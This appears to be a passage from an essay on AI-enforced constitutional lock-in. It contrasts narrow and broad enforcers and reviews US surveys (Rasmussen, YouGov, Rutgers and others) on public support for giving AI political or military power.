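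A narrow enforcer would act only on events that are easy to observe. The French rule of 1791 is a good model, because a machine could check whether troops had come within 59 kilometres of the legislature and whether the legislature had invited them. It would need little judgment and would hardly restrict later voters, who have no obvious reason to want soldiers near their parliament. It would suit a government that feared its army, but it would do nothing about an elected party that took over the courts by passing laws, as Fidesz and PiS did. A government that feared such a party would want a broader enforcer, which would have to judge whether a disputed law was an attack on democracy or an ordinary reform. A broader enforcer would be more likely to make mistakes, and the objection to binding later majorities would be stronger.

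### What surveys show about public support

Some surveys suggest that many people are willing to give AI political power. The closest to this question is Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025). It was sponsored by the Heartland Institute, whose spokesman called the results evidence of "an incredibly dangerous trajectory". Other surveys, which ask about trust or particular decisions, suggest more caution. YouGov (2026) asked Americans how much they trusted AI to make ethical or unbiased decisions, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers decisions such as loans and parole.

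| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39, October–November 2025 | Take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control most public policy | 41% support, 49% oppose |
| Rasmussen Reports | The same | Let an advanced AI system determine individuals' and families' rights | 36% support, 56% oppose |
| Rasmussen Reports | The same | Let an advanced AI system control the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths from war | 35% support, 56% oppose |
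| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, March–April 2026 | Trust AI to make ethical decisions | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all |
| Rutgers | US adults | Let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority | Fewer than 10% would |

The wording probably explains part of the difference. Rasmussen Reports gave an appealing purpose in its military question, fewer deaths from war, while the Rutgers researchers emphasized that no human would supervise the AI. The samples also differ. Rasmussen Reports surveyed only people under 40, and support for AI control of the militaries was higher among those aged 18 to 24 than among those in their late thirties.

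Responses differed by race and ethnicity, which is relevant to the minority region in the example. Only 29 per cent of white respondents would let AI determine people's rights, compared with 46 per cent of black and 50 per cent of Hispanic respondents. People who expect unfair treatment from elected majorities may be more willing to try an alternative. But the groups may also differ in age, party or familiarity with AI, and the published percentages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

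Other surveys also show distrust of politicians. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) reports the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that 58 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. Only 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than representatives could, so some people who trust a chatbot more still would not want it to govern. The World Economic Forum's earlier *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans surveyed would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. More recently, *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* found that people in Britain and Japan accepted AI as a tool for members of parliament but strongly resisted letting it take democratic decisions.

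GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that such research is hard to interpret, because attitudes have several sides and people's idea of AI keeps changing. The questions in the table are about whether AI should take decisions in place of today's politicians, whereas lock-in would leave politicians in charge and use AI to stop later ones from breaking certain rules. Someone could reject AI decision-makers and still want lock-in. None of the questions mentions that the arrangement would be permanent, and all the respondents live in the United States, not in a new democracy where people fear the army.
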